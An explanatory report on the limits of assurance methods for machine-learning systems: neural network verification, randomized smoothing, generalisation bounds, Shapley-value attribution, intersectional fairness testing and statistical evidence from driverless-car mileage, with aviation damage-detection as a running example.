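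Each competition case consists of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. Average time limits ranged from 20 seconds to 20 minutes across benchmarks. Nearly a third of the cases came from a single benchmark of small sentence classifiers with 30 inputs. α,β-CROWN solved 91% of the remaining cases.

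These are the winner's results on some of the benchmarks:

| Networks | Inputs | Weights | Cases solved | Proofs among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 186 of 186 | 139 |
| Two-level lattice networks (artificial test cases) | 2 | 17,000 to 67 million | 32 of 32 | 20 |
| Remaining useful life of aircraft equipment | 400–800 | 60,000–262,000 | 62 of 62 | 45 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 | 127 |
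| Traffic sign classifiers with mostly two-valued weights | 2,700–12,000 | 0.9–1.7 million | 36 of 45 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 | 123 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 of 18 | 18 |

Three tools solved every ACAS Xu case within the 116-second limit. The lattice networks show that a verifier can also handle millions of weights if the network has only two inputs and a suitable structure.

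VGG16 takes images the same size as those in the damage camera example. Its 18 properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 values. This is a large advance on 300 ReLUs, but 18 is a small number of cases, and Ladner and colleagues do not give the size of the changes. The largest inputs in the competition, with 1.2 million values, belonged to a Collins Aerospace network in a separate track. Four tools solved all six of its cases, but only by finding one bad input for each, not by proving that none exists.

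The winning tool supports many types of layer, including convolutional layers (which apply the same small filter across an image), recurrent layers and transformers. Networks built from supported layers can still be hard to verify, and no tool proved any property of the traffic sign classifiers.

Developers can train a network to make proofs about it easier, but the network becomes less accurate. One benchmark uses classifiers trained this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures. The standard-width network trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 in every colour value (two of the 255 brightness steps) classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and the verifier could prove the answer stable for 66.0%. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary networks exceed 95% accuracy on the same pictures, and 95% is also the MLEAP target for the damage camera.

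Memory also limits verification, because a verifier usually has to fit the weights and its own working matrices on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured a peak of about 27 GB for a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 units. Dividing the work between two processors halved the memory each needed. For deeper networks, however, this method had to use interval bounds in places, which made the limits much looser, by up to 5.6 for one four-layer network and up to 792 for a six-layer one. The limits were still correct, but a limit that is off by hundreds rarely proves anything useful.

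Verifiers can also have bugs. In the main track, α,β-CROWN returned one incorrect result and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, returned 94. These counts include missing counterexamples as well as false proofs. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second, solving 3,108 cases with no incorrect results. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require verifiers to output proofs that another program can check. Such proofs would also help aircraft developers, since EASA might then not require them to qualify the verifier.

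### Transformers

The competition's 200 transformer cases use two models with about 60% accuracy. Their designers reduced the models to only two or three layers and replaced one type of layer with another that is easier to verify. The properties to be proved allow each colour value in an image to change by 1/255. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, while the competition's winner reported 123. However, the designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so this benchmark may not expose false proofs. ACT also returned ten incorrect results on other benchmarks.

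The multiplications in attention layers make transformers harder to verify. A ReLU's graph consists of two straight pieces, but the graph of a product is a curved surface, which verifiers enclose between flat planes. For example, if q and k each lie between −1 and 1, one valid upper limit on their product is q − k + 1. At q = 1 and k = −1, this limit is 3, although the product is −1. The alternative limit, k − q + 1, is exact there but is 3 at q = −1 and k = 1, where the product is also −1.

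In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) combine the two planes by writing the lower of them as a formula with a ReLU, which lets them use existing methods for bounding ReLUs. On 1,400 tasks with ten sentiment classifiers, including the small language model TinyBERT, their bounds were tighter than an earlier method's in most cases. They still describe transformer verification as "at a very early stage".

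*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports results for all of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. For 20 of 50 samples, its method certified that the predicted next token (a word or part of a word) would stay the same within a radius of 0.002. The method multiplies an error estimate by a safety factor of 2. When the researchers used a factor of 1.5, their attacks on the model showed that two certificates were false. The larger factor produced no known false certificates in 150 GPT-2 checks, but passing tests gives weaker assurance than a proof that the factor is always large enough. Each certificate also covers only one token, and a useful answer may contain hundreds.

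### What a proof around one image leaves out

Most of the image proofs in the competition concern local robustness. For an image x and a largest allowed change ε, the verifier proves that every x′ with

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i

gets the same answer as x. If ε is 1/255, each value may move by one brightness step. If a cloud passes over the aircraft and darkens every pixel by 20 steps, the new photograph falls outside the region and the proof no longer applies. Proofs around 10,000 test images cover 10,000 tiny regions and leave out the images between them.

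Verifiers can model some physical changes directly, but often only on a tiny scale. The competition's MetaRoom benchmark covers indoor robots whose cameras move or turn slightly. Three tools solved 99 of its 100 cases, 93 of them with proofs. The cameras typically moved 0.01 millimetres or turned 0.00025 degrees, far less than a technician's hand moves.

The MLEAP Consortium also found that tools mostly prove local properties unless the dimension is low. It considers local proofs useful if developers define the property well. For example, they suit EASA's idea of stability under sensor noise, because noise changes many values by small amounts. But proofs that each cover only inputs near one test image don't provide the evidence for the whole operational design domain (ODD) that EASA also suggests.

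When a network has few inputs, verifiers can cover a whole state space. The competition's cersyve benchmark uses control tasks with two to six state variables and tests whether a safety condition holds for every state within fixed limits. Three tools solved all 12 cases, showing that six of the networks satisfied the condition and six did not.

No useful classifier is robust at every point, because any classifier that can give more than one answer has a boundary where a tiny change in the input switches the answer. Athavale and colleagues therefore define global robustness so that two nearby inputs must get the same answer only if the network is confident about both. A small change can still turn a confident answer into an uncertain one, which is acceptable if a person reviews uncertain cases.

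The verifier then has to compare two runs of the network over all pairs of nearby inputs, instead of checking one run on inputs near a fixed image. Earlier tools for this problem could handle networks with up to 15 ReLUs. Athavale and colleagues handled networks with 500 ReLUs in one layer, or six layers of 50, which is the size of an ACAS Xu network. Their largest input had 561 values, while a color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 268 times as many.

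Another approach is to verify the classifier together with an image generator that has only a few inputs. In one competition benchmark, the generator draws a picture from the distance to a vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from that picture. The verifier checks whether the estimate stays close to the true distance when all five inputs vary within small ranges. The winning verifier solved 20 of 21 cases, even though some of the networks had tens of millions of weights.

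This makes the region meaningful because it covers a range of distances instead of arbitrary pixel changes. A similar benchmark for steering an aircraft along a taxiway has four inputs, and nine tools solved all 60 cases. But the proofs hold only for pictures the generator can produce. If it never produces wet tarmac, the proofs don't cover it, so developers still have to show that the generator represents the real camera well.

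### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids most of the limits on model size because it uses only a classifier's outputs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave its standard guarantee in 2019. The method runs the classifier on many copies of an image, each with different random noise added, and returns the most common answer. The guarantee applies to this whole procedure, called the "smoothed" classifier, rather than to the original classifier.

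Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the most common answer has a probability of at least p. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every image within a distance of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) converts the probability into a number of standard deviations, so p = 97.7% gives 2. With colour values from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.5, the radius is then 1. This radius is an L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values. Developers have to estimate p from samples, so each guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. In the original experiments, the researchers used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of error. On ImageNet, they could guarantee a correct answer within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of test images.

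A radius of 1 sounds large when colour values run only from 0 to 1, but it has to cover the changes to all the values together. If every value changes by the same amount, each can change by at most 1/√d, where d is the number of values:

| Image | Values | Guaranteed change per value | Brightness steps (out of 255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 784 | 0.036 | 9.1 |
| CIFAR-10 picture | 3,072 | 0.018 | 4.6 |
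| 224 × 224 colour photograph | 150,528 | 0.0026 | 0.66 |

For the large photograph, the guarantee covers any change to one colour value, but it doesn't cover darkening the whole image by even one step.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues showed in 2020 that choosing a different kind of noise doesn't generally stop the guarantees from weakening as the number of input values, d, grows. For a broad class of methods that add noise independently to each value, if all the values can change at once, the largest change per value that is guaranteed not to alter the prediction shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

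Developers can compensate with stronger noise if the larger image shows the same content in more detail. Cohen and colleagues pointed out that high-resolution images remain recognisable under more noise. If a developer doubles the width and height of an image, averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise. The developer can therefore double σ, which doubles R, and since √d also doubles, the guaranteed change per value stays the same. This works for an object that fills the picture, such as a large dent, but not for a crack one pixel wide, which strong noise would hide.

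Hu and colleagues applied smoothing to camera movement instead of pixel values, which involves far fewer dimensions but requires an accurate model of how each movement changes the image.

### Bounds on average error

The classic generalisation bound in EASA's concept paper, which gives an upper limit on the gap between a model's average error in training and in service, was too loose to help the damage camera's developers. Researchers call a bound vacuous if its upper limit on the error rate is 100% or more, because no model's error rate can exceed 100%.

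The MLEAP Consortium tried several newer bounds, first on miniature models and then on its aviation tasks. For moderately sized networks, some bounds were precise enough to increase confidence that test performance would hold up, but the results for deep networks were inconclusive. The Consortium warned that some bounds based on the size of the weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so the network with the better bound may perform worse on new data.

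Compression can give better bounds for large networks. A network may have millions of weights but still be simple in the sense that a short file can describe it. If the file has C bits, there are at most 2^C possible models of that length, and the bound is

gap ≤ √[(C · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2N]

As before, N is the number of independent training examples and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. The number of weights affects the bound only through the size of the compressed file.

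In 2019, Zhou and colleagues used a more refined version to obtain the first non-vacuous bound for an ImageNet classifier. The bound limited the error rate to about 96%, whereas random guessing among the 1,000 classes would be wrong 99.9% of the time. This was a theoretical advance, but an aircraft developer needs much stronger evidence.

Lotfi and colleagues later obtained non-vacuous bounds for language models, first at the size of GPT-2 and then for LLaMA 2 with 70 billion weights. In the GPT-2 work, larger models had better bounds because they were easier to compress. More training data also helps. Storing 70 billion weights at two bits each takes 140 billion bits, but with two trillion training tokens, the formula above would give a gap of only 0.16. The researchers needed a different theorem because tokens in running text aren't independent. Their bound applies to the average error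 in predicting the next token, not to whether an answer is true or safe.

For the damage camera, by contrast, MLEAP's dataset contained only 3,659 images. With δ = 5%, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.5 would require a model that fits in about 330 bytes. Developers could start with a network trained on other images and count only the bits that describe their changes to it, but 330 bytes would allow very few changes. A separate random test set would give a much tighter limit on average error.

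## Do explanation and fairness tools carry over to larger models and inputs?

An inspector can have proof that small changes won't alter the damage camera's answer and still not know which part of the photograph led to it. Explanation tools try to show what led to an answer by scoring each feature of the input, such as a table column, a pixel or a word. The best-known tool, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which come from a game theory formula for dividing a payoff among the people who earned it together.

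### Shapley values with three features

Suppose a simple model estimates the chance that a dent needs repair from its length, its depth and how close it is to a rivet. To explain one estimate, a developer runs the model with every subset of the three features and puts stand-in values in place of the rest:

| Features the model receives | Estimated chance of repair |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Length | 30% |
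| Depth | 20% |
| Rivet | 10% |
| Length and depth | 50% |
| Length and rivet | 30% |
| Depth and rivet | 40% |
| All three | 70% |

The developer then adds the features one at a time, in each of the six possible orders, and averages the increase from each feature. Depth adds 10 points in the two orders where it comes first, 20 when it follows length alone, 30 when it follows the rivet alone, and 40 in the two orders where it comes last. Its Shapley value is the average, 25 points. Length also gets 25 and the rivet gets 10, so the three values add up to the 60 points between 10% and 70%.

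Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give the general formula for feature i among d features:

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S plus i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the output when the model receives only the features in S.

Three features have 8 subsets, ten have 1,024 and thirty have more than a billion. Trying every subset of the damage camera's colour values is therefore infeasible. The exact calculation is NP-hard in general (*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, 2026), so no known method is fast in every case.

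Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that Shapley values are much easier to calculate for linear models, decision trees and groups of trees that add up their outputs. The problem stays hard for groups of trees that decide by majority vote, and for neural networks even with the simplest kind of stand-in value for missing features. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) found that the calculation is efficient for neural networks with two-valued weights if their width and sparsity stay fixed, but that limiting the depth alone isn't enough.

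### What replaces a missing feature

A neural network needs a number in every input position, so a developer can't simply leave a feature out. The simplest stand-in is a fixed baseline, such as zero. Chen and colleagues use a model that includes a person's gender to show how arbitrary this can be. Being male gets a Shapley value of zero if male is coded as 0 and −10 if it is coded as 1, although both versions of the model make the same predictions. In photographs, pixels that match the baseline can't get any credit. With a black baseline, a black scorch mark from a lightning strike gets no credit, even if it is the reason the camera reported damage.

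Developers can instead take the missing values from other records in the data. This avoids a single arbitrary baseline but produces combinations that never occur, such as a photo of one aircraft with patches from photos of others. The scores then depend partly on how the model handles inputs it will never receive in use.

A third option is to use only values that fit the features the model still receives. These values are hard to estimate when there are many features, because few records match on all of them. This method can also give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues describe a model for predicting deaths that didn't use body mass index. The index still scored highly because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use. Chen and colleagues recommend this option for learning what information a model depends on, and values from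 other records for learning which inputs its formula uses.

### Shortcuts for large inputs

The most general shortcut is to try a random sample of orders. This works for any model and gives the right answer on average, but the scores vary from one sample to the next. Each order needs about one run of the model per feature, so 1,000 orders over every colour value would take about 150 million runs for one photograph.

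Grouping pixels reduces the number of model runs. Dividing the photograph into a 7-by-7 grid gives 49 features, so 1,000 random orders take about 50,000 runs. But this assumes that the pixels in a square belong together. If a dent and a rivet share a square, they get a single score and the inspector can't tell which mattered. Other methods consider only combinations of neighbouring pixels or words, which assumes that distant parts of an input don't interact.

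A single score per feature also doesn't show which features act in combination. In the dent example, depth and the rivet together add 20 points that neither adds alone, and the Shapley values give 10 of them to each. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) looks for such combinations in text and images. The method hides random sets of words, records the language model's output each time, and trains a group of decision trees to predict those outputs. It then reads the most important combinations from the trees.

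On inputs with about 60 to 512 features, ProxySPEX predicted the effect of hiding words or image patches 15% to 25% better than a method that scores each feature separately. It needed about a tenth as many model runs as its predecessor. Even so, the experiments used up to nearly 37,000 runs to explain one prediction about a 512-word film review. The language models were also small by current standards, with at most 8 billion weights.

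The method assumes that only a few combinations matter, and that these contain smaller ones that also matter. In two tasks, Butler and colleagues found that over 80% of the smaller combinations they looked for were important too. *SPEX* (2025) warns that the earlier version can also fail if many combinations contribute.

A further complication is that language models may answer the same prompt differently each time. *llmSHAP* (2025) describes storing the first answer to each version of the prompt and reusing it. This restores the mathematical properties of Shapley values, but it may make users think the model is more predictable than it is.

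### When a score is no better than a guess

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that these scores can be worthless for answering what-if questions, though people often use them for that purpose. For example, a positive score for depth may not help predict whether a deeper dent would get a higher estimate.

Suppose a model estimates the chance that a dent needs repair from its depth alone. It gives a 5 mm dent a 60% chance, and its average estimate over the comparison data is 40%. The scores must add up to the difference, so depth, as the only feature, gets a score of +20 points. That score would be the same whether the estimate for a 6 mm dent was higher, lower or unchanged, so it can't be used to predict how the estimate would change with depth.

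The theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline data. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from a baseline to the input.

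The questions it covers concern how the output changes when a feature moves within a chosen range around the input. A rejected loan applicant may ask whether to raise or lower some figure, and a hospital may ask whether an X-ray classifier responds to a watermark. For any rule that answers from the scores alone,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour the model has, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting that a behaviour is absent, each for the least favourable model. A coin toss scores 50% on both, which already reaches the limit.

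The result applies only to model classes rich enough to include piecewise linear functions, such as ordinary neural networks. It doesn't cover linear models, which SHAP describes correctly. Nor does it apply to the plain gradient (the model's sensitivity at the input itself), which reliably shows the effect of very small changes to the input.

The theorem concerns the least favourable model, so trained networks could behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested small networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods, including the gradient and LIME, sometimes did much better on tables but not on images. The image result is less relevant to the damage camera because the researchers asked about single pixels, while an inspector wants to know about a dent.

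They recommend running the model on many changed inputs instead. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and a developer wants to know whether changes of up to 5% in some features can move the output by more than 1%. With ten features, about 20,000 runs give a 90% chance of detecting such a change. The same chance takes five runs with one feature and about 200 million with twenty, so direct testing also becomes impractical unless the developer can narrow the question to a few features.

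### What defenders of attribution answer

In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) fault the properties that researchers require of feature attribution scores. They show that requiring completeness, linearity and a score of zero for any feature with no effect forces different methods towards similar answers when a model is smooth and nearly linear. They keep only linearity and build scores from very simple functions. This gives developers more choice, but they still have to show that the score they choose answers their question.

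Scientists often drop features whose average SHAP score is close to zero. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) show that this can fail. They constructed a model that depends on a feature even though that feature's SHAP value is zero at every real data point. Shuffling each column of the data separately before calculating the scores fixes the problem, and a low average then guarantees that dropping the feature has little effect. This is easy to do with a table, but shuffling every pixel separately across a set of photographs would produce something close to random noise, so a developer would learn little about how the model treats real photographs.

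Correlated features make importance rankings unreliable even when the calculation is exact. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no method can rank all correlated features while staying both faithful to a single model and stable when developers retrain it. Averaging over several trained models gives a steadier ranking, but that ranking may not describe the one model an airline installs. The problem affects almost any photograph, because neighbouring pixels are nearly always correlated.

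*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) accepts that attribution only approximates a model and defends it as a source of hypotheses for scientists to test. That seems right when the test is actually done. An inspector can use the scores to decide where to look on the aircraft, and then examine the metal. But if a developer offers the same scores as evidence that the network ignores paint colour, the theorem applies. Testing the network on photographs of the same dents on differently coloured panels would be much better evidence.

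Oh's defence excludes generative models, where many researchers now study internal features instead. This work, called mechanistic interpretability, tries to identify the parts of a network that carry out a particular computation. It has not replaced attribution, and Butler and colleagues consider the two complementary, since researchers can use attribution to find which inputs matter and then use internal methods to examine how the model uses them. They also applied their attribution method to a language model's attention heads, treating each head as a feature to remove. Internal methods have scaling problems too, and Oh cites proofs that finding a small circuit responsible for a behaviour is typically NP-hard.

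Researchers were still extending Shapley values to large models in 2026. *Shapley in Context* (2026) applies them to language models that read financial text, and lists the computation they require as a limitation. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) uses them to measure how much models that take images and text rely on the text alone. It also outlines a version that scores each word of a long answer separately, which could show whether a model stops using the image partway through.

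### Fair on each attribute, unfair on combinations

The number of groups that a fairness tool has to compare grows as quickly as the number of feature subsets. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two attributes. In a population with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, a classifier approves every Black man and white woman and rejects every Black woman and white man. It approves half of each gender and half of each race, so it passes a fairness check on either attribute alone.

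This also happens by accident. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites experiments in which common methods for making classifiers fairer often met the fairness target on single attributes but missed it substantially on combinations of them.

Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 intersecting groups. A test set of 10,000 people would have only about ten in each group, even if they were spread evenly. If a model is wrong about 10% of the people in one group, a sample of ten people from that group has a 35% chance of containing no errors. Estimating each group's error rate to within five percentage points could take about 385 people per group, or 394,000 in total, and many groups are almost empty in real populations.

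Kearns and colleagues make the problem manageable by giving small groups less weight. Their condition for each group g is

(share of people in g) × (gap between g's rate and the overall rate) ≤ γ

The amount of data needed then grows roughly with the number of attributes instead of the number of groups. But with γ set at 1%, a group with 10% of the population can have a gap of ten percentage points, and a group with 1% or less can have any gap, so the guarantee doesn't protect a group that makes up one in 1,024 people. It is more useful for larger groups defined by only a few attributes, such as women over 60.

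Checking the condition is also hard in the worst case. Kearns and colleagues proved that this check is equivalent to a learning problem in which an auditor tries to predict the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes alone. If the auditor succeeds, its prediction rule identifies a group that the classifier treats differently. Standard learning methods often work well for this, although a failed search doesn't prove that no such group exists. Kearns and colleagues also trained classifiers against such an auditor. On a dataset about crime in US communities, this training approximately equalised false positive rates across groups defined using 18 attributes, and the classifiers remained useful.

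Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed independently, does something similar for predicted probabilities. A model is calibrated if about 30% of the people to whom it assigns a 30% risk turn out to have the outcome. A model can be calibrated overall even if, among the people assigned a 30% risk, the outcome occurs in 20% of one group and 40% of another. Multicalibration requires the model to be approximately calibrated within every group from a chosen collection, including overlapping groups. Kearns and colleagues explain that an efficient algorithm can achieve this if it has a good enough learning method for finding the groups where the model is wrong. Developers still have to choose the groups and know the true outcomes.

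### Images and free text

Photographs and messages are rarely labelled with a person's age or ethnicity. Developers can ask people for this information or use another model to guess it, but wrong guesses hide unfairness. Suppose two groups are the same size and the guesses are right 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to the outcome. A real gap of ten percentage points between the groups would then appear as six.

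Even with correct attributes, a developer needs a way to judge the output. A developer can check radio transcriptions against reference transcripts and compare word error rates between accents if the recordings include enough speakers of each. A chatbot's reply to a request for career advice has no reference answer, so the developer can't calculate false positive rates to compare.

Researchers have mostly responded by writing tests with fixed answers. *FLEX* (2025) describes several. Some present two sentences that differ only in words linked to a group and record which one the model prefers. Others, such as BBQ, ask multiple-choice questions about people from different groups, sometimes without enough information to justify an answer. But *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) found unrepresentative samples and labelling flaws in many widely used fairness datasets.

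### Do fixed fairness tests predict behaviour in use?

The direct evidence is limited but discouraging. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared three fixed tests of bias about gender and occupation with three realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, describing imaginary users and preparing English exercises. Among seven models, the model that scored as least biased on the fixed tests was also the least biased on the realistic tasks only as often as expected by chance. Seven models and one kind of bias can't show whether this is true of every test, but developers shouldn't assume that a good score on a fixed test carries over to realistic tasks.

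One possible reason is that the scores depend on details unrelated to fairness. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, gave 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same questions in 22 formats. The formats differed in how the answer choices appeared and whether the model had to answer before or after giving its reasons. For a typical model and category, the format explained between 55% and 90% of the variation in scores, depending on the measure.

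That figure comes from runs of the same model that differed only in format and random variation, so it doesn't show that format matters more than which model a developer chooses. The rankings are stronger evidence that format matters. In some categories, models moved from one end of the ranking to the other when the format changed. One model's score for bias about physical appearance ranged from −0.002 to +0.122 on a scale from −1 to 1, so it would appear almost unbiased in one format and noticeably biased in another.

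Tang and colleagues propose observing how models behave in conversation. Two copies of a model discuss a test question, one of them with an identity such as "a Black physician". The researchers measure how often each copy adopts the other's answer after a disagreement, and whether this changes with the identity. Over 8 million conversations, each model showed patterns that held across different sets of questions. This makes the measure more stable than the fixed tests, but a debate between two copies of a model over a quiz question is still very different from a customer asking for help.

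General accuracy isn't a safe substitute for a fairness test either. In *HALF* (2025), a small Llama model was about as accurate as commercial models on neutral mental-health texts, but its results changed sharply depending on which group the people described belonged to. The paper's medical figures are weaker support for this claim because they measure whether misleading framing sways a diagnosis, not whether results differ between groups. The three models it discusses in detail also rank in the same order on accuracy and on resistance to the framing.

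Testing the model on its intended task avoids most of these mismatches, but the result applies only to that task. A model that treats girls and boys alike in bedtime stories may still describe women and men differently in job references.

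## Can random testing or runtime monitoring make up for missing coverage?

A developer who tests a system on a random sample of its real work doesn't have to list the conditions of use first. Each test either succeeds or fails, and the share of failures estimates the failure rate. If the true rate is p and the developer runs n independent tests, the standard error of the estimate is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

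The number of dimensions does not appear in this formula. If the damage camera makes 40 errors on 1,000 randomly chosen photographs, its estimated error rate is 4%, plus or minus 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence. The margin would be the same for a system with five inputs as for one with 150,528, because the developer is estimating a single average and doesn't need to fill any cells.

A system that passes every test may still have a failure rate above zero. If each test fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The developer can rule out any rate that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The highest rate left is the one where

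(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If the camera makes no errors on n random photographs, its error rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. That limit is about 1% for 300 photographs and about 0.1% for 3,000. A single error raises it to about 4.7/n.

### The price of a random sample

The limit applies to the average over all use, so it is a weak guarantee for any rare condition. If a condition makes up a share s of use and the system fails on a fraction f of those inputs, they add s × f to the overall failure rate. A test without failures therefore only guarantees that

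f ≤ 3 / (n × s)

After 100,000 photographs without an error, the camera's overall error rate is below 0.003%. But if one photograph in 10,000 shows lightning damage at night, the camera could still miss the damage in 30% of those photographs. If the airline then moved its inspections to the night shift and such photographs became 100 times as common, the overall error rate could rise to 0.3%.

The sample also has to come from real use, or from a simulator with the right target distribution. The tests must be independent, which successive frames of one video are not. Finally, the system must stay the same. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that any software update or change in the surroundings could invalidate earlier experience.

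Confirming a very low failure rate by testing takes an enormous sample. For large aircraft, the usual regulatory standard is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate takes about three billion hours without a failure, which is 342,000 years for one aircraft flying day and night, or 34 years for 10,000 of them. The NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in 1993 that the time required makes it infeasible to measure the reliability of life-critical software by testing.

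### Driverless miles since 2016

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, made the same kind of calculation for driverless cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the rule of three gives 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Stricter questions need many more miles:

| What the developer wants to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
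|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, after no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row is based on the number of failures needed to estimate a rate to within 20%, which is about (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96. At the human rate, 96 deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles. The mileage in the third row gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

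Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove self-driving cars safe by test driving them before selling them. At the time, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. This is almost exactly the distance in the first calculation, which assumed no deaths. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) describes a January 2025 crash in San Francisco in which a Tesla hit a line of cars at a red light at 98 miles per hour. It killed a person in one car, which then bumped a stationary, empty Waymo. Counting this one fatal crash raises the upper limit to about 1.7 per 100 million miles, above the human rate of 1.09. The Waymo clearly didn't cause the crash, but these statistics count every crash a car is involved in. Waymo gives no separate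 result for deaths because it still has too few miles for the result to be statistically significant.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger and comes from several methods. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) carried out an independent comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims.

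| Comparison with human drivers | Driverless miles | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with a serious injury or death | −95% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with any reported injury | −82% |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Crashes that people would normally report to police | −68% |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | Property damage claims | −88% |
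| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | Injury claims | −92% |

Waymo counts its crashes from reports that the federal road safety regulator requires. Its human benchmark uses police reports and mileage from the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo also raises the benchmark's injury rate, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

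Teoh and colleagues accounted for unreported crashes differently, by reading descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judging whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Of the crashes they judged reportable, 64 involved driverless Waymos, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The judgements were subjective, though at least two of the three researchers had to agree. Nearly half of the 64 cars were empty, which lowers the number of injuries but doesn't explain why there were fewer crashes.

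The choice of benchmark makes a large difference in some cities. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a crash rate 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures count different kinds of crash and cover different years, but the benchmark probably also explains part of the gap. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's cars with human drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland, although the cars mostly worked in the dense city. Waymo's weighting by location seems fairer, because human drivers also crash more often on dense city streets.

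Koopman warns that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering baseline, but critics can also choose a poor one. *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026) covered a report from Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans that put Waymo's rate of serious crashes at 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire cars. The researchers later retracted the comparison because of discrepancies in the city's data.

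Even with perfect city data, the comparison would have been weak because it relied on only three Waymo crashes, including the one in San Francisco. Three crashes are consistent with a long-run average between 0.6 and 8.8. Waymo's own figures also imply only about three serious crashes, but its human benchmark predicts 58. Even 8.8 crashes would be 85% fewer than 58, so Waymo's conclusion holds despite the small number of crashes.

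The figures combine many software releases, so Koopman's objection about updates remains partly unanswered. However, Teoh and colleagues note that earlier studies found crash rates 64% and 55% lower than those of human drivers, so the advantage has persisted as the software changed.

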